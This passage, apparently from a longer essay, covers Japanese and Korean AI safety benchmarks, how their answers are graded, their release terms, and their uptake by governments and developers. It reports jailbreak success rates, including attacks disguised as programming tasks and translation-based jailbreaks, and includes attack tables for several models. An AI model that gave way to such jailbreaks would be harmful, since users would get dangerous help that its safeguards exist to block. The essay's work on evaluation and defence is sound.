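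Automation can make a benchmark look larger than it is. KSAFE-MM has 14,135 items, but 11,350 of them are jailbreak versions of the same 1,135 Korean questions, ten for each. These versions are useful for testing how well safeguards hold up. On Gemma 3 27B, the attack success rate was 13.4% for the plain questions and 74.2% for versions disguised as programming tasks. But the jailbreak versions add no new Korean harms, so the number of distinct questions is a better measure of coverage.

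Generated items still need local reviewers. Native Korean speakers among the authors checked the output for KSAFE-MM, which the telecoms company KT built with Korea University, even though KT promotes the method as working without cultural experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. Three other Korean researchers, who had no part in building it, then rated a sample of 110 items. They judged all of the items culturally appropriate and about 92% of them harmful. On average, two raters agreed on harmfulness only 74% of the time, which suggests that a team should write down what counts as harmful before reviewing begins.

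Another check is for duplicates. In December 2024 the AnswerCarefully group found that two test questions from version 1 were also in the development file of version 2. A model trained on the new version and tested on the old one would already have seen the answers to those two questions.

### Scoring the answers

AnswerCarefully avoids rewarding useless answers by using a five-point scale adapted from the one Meta used for Llama 2. A rating of 1 or 2 means the answer contains a safety violation, 3 means it is safe but unhelpful, and 4 or 5 means it is safe and reasonably helpful. Suzuki and colleagues report both the share of violations and the share of acceptable answers (4 or 5), so a model that gives only safe but unhelpful answers would show no violations but also no acceptable answers.

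Three people rated the answers of 12 models to 183 questions, almost 6,600 ratings in total. Few small teams can collect human ratings for each new model, so GPT-4 was also tested as a grader. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average human rating (1 would be perfect agreement). When GPT-4 could see the safe answer that the annotators had written, the correlation rose to 0.67, about the same as between two human raters. Safe answers are therefore worth writing even for a dataset that will be used only for evaluation.

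The rule for combining graders' verdicts also affects the measured attack success rate. KSAFE-MM uses two model graders and counts an answer as harmful if either one labels it harmful. On the Korean half, this gives an average rate of 30.9%. Requiring both graders to label an answer harmful would lower the average to 13.8%. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking are the same under either rule, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

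### What training on AnswerCarefully did

To test whether the dataset improved a model, Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned LLM-jp-13B-v2.0, training it further on examples of good answers. They used about 132,000 general examples, with or without the AnswerCarefully development questions. Because those questions were a small part of the mix, they also tried repeating them 16 times. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the 336 test questions and to a separate Japanese test of general usefulness, which was scored from 1 to 10.

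| Training data | Violations | Acceptable answers | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| With version 1 | 35.7% | 53.8% | 3.78 |
| With version 1, repeated 16 times | 21.8% | 63.0% | 3.68 |
| With version 2 | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| With version 2, repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

Adding version 2 once, as about 1% of the training examples, cut violations by more than a third. Repeating it cut them by about two thirds, and usefulness didn't fall. This is encouraging for a small team, since a few paid writers could write 1,464 examples.

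The test has two weaknesses. Its questions come from the same project and the same categories as the training questions, so it can't show how the model handles risky requests of a different kind. And a test of general usefulness contains few harmless questions that look harmful, so it could miss over-refusal. In February 2026, the working group addressed the second problem by releasing a "borderline" set. Some of its questions use words with two meanings. The characters for cannabis, for example, are also the name of a railway station in Hokkaido. The set has only 65 test questions, so it can reveal a serious problem but not a slight one.

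Another team's results suggest that the first weakness is real. *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues, 2025) combined 301 social groups with 12 sentence patterns, such as "Why are [group] so...", to make 3,612 Japanese prompts. An LLM-jp model refused 0.3% of them, compared with 12.2% for Google's Gemma 2 and 29.3% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Yet LLM-jp had already trained that model on version 2 of AnswerCarefully, according to the model page for *llm jp 3 13b instruct*.

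A low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault, because some of the prompts ask for something good about a group such as accountants, and AnswerCarefully teaches models to correct a prejudice more often than to refuse to discuss it. But the LLM-jp model also gave the most toxic replies of the three, so its training evidently did not carry over well to these prompts. Nakanishi and colleagues tested only one model from each country, and the Japanese one was the weakest in general ability, so the result is weak evidence about Japanese models as a group.

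It also describes an old model. LLM-jp later trained "Instruct3" versions on a further dataset, ac-self-inst, made up of machine-generated comparisons between safer and less safe answers. NII-LLMC, the National Institute of Informatics centre that now develops AnswerCarefully, reports in *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3* that these versions are much safer and almost as useful. LLM-jp has since moved on to its 4.1 series.

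### Setting the release terms

A safety dataset is also a list of requests that may get past a model's safeguards, so its makers have to decide who can have it. The terms of NII-LLMC's *AnswerCarefully Dataset* let anyone use the data, including to train commercial products, but only to improve the safety of language models, in Japanese or any other language. Users may not use it to attack or weaken safeguards. They also may not pass the data on, which lets the centre correct errors in one place.

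KSAFE-MM has stricter terms, which allow only verified researchers to use it, and only for non-commercial research. The drawback of such terms is that a company can't simply add the questions to its training data, even to fix the failures they expose. Its makers also released computer-generated images in place of the photographs they had found online, keeping only links to the originals, after finding that models failed about as often on the generated images as on the real ones.

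Kim, Lim and colleagues review each request for KoRSET by hand. They published the code that scores answers but withheld the code that generates prompts, because it could produce new attacks as easily as new tests. Other researchers can therefore check KoRSET's results, but a team that wants to use CAGE in its own language has to rebuild much of it from the paper's description. Datumo itself produced the extension to Japanese and Thai.

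## Whether the work gains influence

A dataset changes how models behave only if someone who trains, tests or regulates them uses it. The clearest case so far is a test that several governments ran together.

### Use by governments

Singapore's AI safety institute led a test of two models in ten languages, working with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, they produced over 6,000 new translations of prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Native speakers checked the translations, and each institute had people label the models' answers.

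The English set had 699 prompts, including 48 from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese dataset, which made up a third of the privacy prompts. Satoshi Sekine, who urged Japan's developers to build a shared benchmark, was among the contributors. The national dataset reached an international test quickly. The institutes published their first summary in February 2025, ten months after the first release of AnswerCarefully.

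The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. Jailbreaks were the most effective attacks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

The more useful finding was that the model grader's results looked similar across languages until people checked them. Its labels differed from the human ones for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. Most often, it had passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader passed this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer failed it. Better grading instructions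 might fix that mistake without a native speaker, but they would do less to make the grader consider regional context, which the Cantonese reviewers reported it ignored.

The choice of languages depended partly on who worked at the institutes. Telugu was included although India did not take part, and Canada's institute handled Cantonese, while Hausa and Yoruba were absent. One fluent employee, even on another continent, may therefore do more to get a language tested than a published dataset. But distance also caused problems, because the Canadian team translated its prompts for Hong Kong and then judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some prompts no longer described any misuse.

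The test had little direct power over developers. Its advice was voluntary, and it used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, open models that were not among the most advanced. The first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns readers not to take the results as a sign that any system is safe or fit for release.

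South Korea's institute had tested many more models, 42 by August 2026, but none before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The country has no legal channel for inspecting a model in advance. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in government testing before launch, and the UK's institute has tested an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated corporate network. The early access that Money Today describes is mainly for measuring hacking ability, so it offers no obvious opportunity for a specialist in Korean-language harms.

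A late finding can still affect the next model if the developer adds a test for it. South Korea's science ministry points out that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, whereas its institute has done so for Kakao's Kanana. A Korean researcher probably has a better chance of influencing Korean models than American ones.

### Use by AI developers

Developers' published tests show which languages they check, though not everything they do internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model in September, describes tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model answered harmlessly 94.67% of the time when it had no standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's consumer site, where it has some. Japanese is not on the list, although AnswerCarefully's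 terms let any company use it to improve safety. A good free dataset is evidently not enough to get a language into a major developer's published tests. (Fable 5.2 followed in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.)

Each of those percentages pools all seven languages. Suppose the languages had equal numbers of prompts and the model was harmless 97% of the time in six of them but only 80% in Korean. The pooled rate would be about 94.6%, almost the same as the published one, and a Korean reader couldn't tell that the model did worse in Korean. Anthropic breaks down some failures by topic and reports that most of the model's decline relative to Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports its main tests of harmful requests by type of harm, not by language.

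In a brief of July 2026, two months before these cards, the Frontier Model Forum advised against relying on a single aggregate score. The brief recommends reporting results separately for each language, dialect and category of harm, checking model graders separately in each language, and using tests that native speakers write from the start. It cites the governments' joint test, including the grader's errors in Japanese and Telugu. Language work has thus reached the developers' industry body through governments, though the companies have not necessarily changed their practice.

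The brief covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluations in these areas. Evaluators also need expertise in the weapons or in hacking. They are trying to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. For a Korean test, someone has to find out what a person could already learn from Korean websites and textbooks, which an English search would not show. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers and governments to build such baselines and to train more people who have both the language skills and the technical expertise.

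Few newcomers could start on this work alone. The questions may be dangerous, so developers increasingly keep them private, and export-control laws can restrict which nationalities may see them. A biologist or security specialist who speaks Korean is much better placed than a linguist who would have to learn biology and then get access. Government institutes are the most plausible place to do this work because, according to the brief, they are natural partners for native-language tests and can provide secure facilities.

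For less sensitive harms, companies have already joined a benchmark that began outside the main laboratories. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 5,500 test items for ten countries, each tested in one main language. AIM Intelligence, a Korean company that sells red-teaming services, led the project, with co-authors from Microsoft, South Korea's safety institute, the telecoms company KT and the carmaker BMW. In a press release, AIM Intelligence (2026) credits Microsoft's red team with setting the initial direction by raising the need for multilingual and multicultural tests. This is the company's own account, but three of the paper's co-authors work at Microsoft.

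For each country, the benchmark has 450 jailbreak prompts about harms such as local scams, hate speech and election disinformation. Another 100 prompts are ordinary requests for help that mention something offensive or illegal there, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. A model passes these if it detects the problem without being asked.

| Model | Successful attacks, US | Successful attacks, South Korea | Successful attacks, UAE | Successful attacks, ten-country average | Cultural problems noticed, ten-country average |
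|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The attack rates include answers that gave only partial or indirect guidance, so they are higher than a count of only seriously harmful answers would be. The prompts also differ between countries, so the gap between the US and South Korea could come from the language, the country or the particular attacks. Still, Grok 4.20 was by far the safest on American prompts, whereas tests with translated prompts had found earlier versions safer outside English. A developer that relied only on translated tests could easily miss this difference.

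XL-SafetyBench gives developers a reason to look at particular countries, and its licence lets them use the items commercially. It has also brought Korean researchers into direct contact with a large American company. The launch announcement could not show whether the benchmark has led any developer to change a model.

### What it does for a researcher's career

Zheng-Xin Yong, a Malaysian researcher, is the best-known individual success. Yong was the first author of the 2023 study that used translation to jailbreak GPT-4. According to Yong's undated web page, the study won a best-paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and *New Scientist* covered it. The page also lists an internship at Meta, a collaboration with Cohere's research lab, and follow-up work on how safety training and attacks carry over between languages.

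This is some evidence that a finding about neglected languages can attract attention from large laboratories. It is weaker evidence for specializing in one's *own* language, because the study used machine translation and its success depended more on a good question and a quick experiment than on native knowledge. Yong was also a doctoral student at Brown University in the United States, with an established supervisor, and had already published on adapting language models to low-resource languages. Someone with the same idea in Nairobi or Jakarta might have struggled much more to get it noticed, given the lack of contacts that Khvostov describes.

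The page also doesn't show that the jailbreak study led to the positions at Meta and Cohere. Yong also helped build Aya, Cohere's multilingual model, which won its own award, and that work could have led to them instead. When the page was written, Yong was still looking for a full-time research job in industry.

Successes are also much easier to find than failures, because researchers whose benchmarks attract few citations and no job offers are unlikely to write about it. Yong's career therefore shows that the route is possible, but not how often it works. To estimate that fairly, someone would have to follow everyone who started such a project in a given year and compare them with similar people who chose another topic.

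A person's role in a project also affects their influence. XL-SafetyBench used 20 native speakers, two for each country, all with relevant expertise and at least 15 years' residence there. Ten were co-authors and ten were freelancers. The co-authors can point to a publication alongside Microsoft and a government institute, though the freelancers may have worked just as carefully. Someone who wants influence would therefore do well to ask for authorship and a part in designing the test before agreeing to label its items.

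### Why the specialty might stay marginal

One objection is that much of this work concerns offensive or biased answers, while many people in AI safety care most about catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum also says that existing multilingual benchmarks concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety. For example, XL-SafetyBench's harm categories include crime, self-harm and discrimination but not weapons.

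There are exceptions, especially in government work. ROK-FORTRESS, which Scale AI built with South Korea's institute, covers weapons. For the joint test, Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity benchmarks as well as everyday prompts, to learn whether a model's hacking ability changed with the language. The cybersecurity part involved over 130,000 prompts and 40 multi-step tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A language specialist can therefore work on severe risks, but usually needs either a partner with technical expertise or a government employer. The objection has less force for people who consider scams and hate speech important in their own right, as many reasonably do.

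Automation threatens the advice more directly, because the advice assumes that native speakers are scarce and hard to replace. In XL-SafetyBench, language models did most of the writing. A model with web search proposed local harms, and another checked them. Models then wrote 16 candidate questions for each type of harm and cut them to four, and two native speakers chose three of those. Other models turned the chosen questions into jailbreaks. OpenAI also uses models to invent attacks for training and testing. If two people can supply the local knowledge for a country's 550 items, the field may soon need far fewer benchmark writers than the shortage of publications suggests.

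The native speakers were still important because they could reject any harm or question that was wrong for their country. Without them, a developer would have had to rely on one model to check whether another had understood Korean rental fraud. People also had to check the grader. In the seven countries where Choi, Kim and colleagues compared it with human labels, the two agreed on 82.9% of jailbreak answers. They disagreed on about one in six, enough to matter when two models have similar scores. Automation seems likely to shift the work from writing items to deciding what to test and checking the results. That makes each expert more productive, but it also favours teams that can build the pipeline over individuals who only know the language.

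The specialty would also shrink if safety training in English, or in a few major languages, carried over to the rest. XL-SafetyBench offers some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted more than 90% of the attacks in every country, even though many involved local institutions that its developers are unlikely to have covered individually. If other companies can match this with better general training, a researcher who improves that training could do more for Hausa speakers than one who writes a Hausa dataset. The researcher would still need Hausa tests to confirm that the training worked, but one good test might be enough for several years.

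Besides refusing attacks, models need to detect cultural problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 87% of those in the American prompts but only 48% of those in the Indian ones. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain such failures. Ten leading models recognized the problem in 200 short questions about local taboos and laws 83.2% of the time on average, but only 49.9% of the time when the same problem was a passing detail in a longer request. A model may correctly answer that a gift is offensive in France and still help someone choose it, and more French training data might not fix that.

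Results like these can lead from one country's taboos to general questions about alignment, such as why models fail to use what they know. Another is whether a model has the same values in every language, which Anthropic addressed in a July 2026 study. In a small example, reviewers in the governments' joint test noticed that refusals were less direct in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" can seem rude. If that politeness also made a model less willing to tell Korean users that they were wrong, an honesty test in English would not detect it. A Korean speaker could investigate this with a few hundred paired questions, and the result would interest people who study honesty in models, even those with no interest in Korean.
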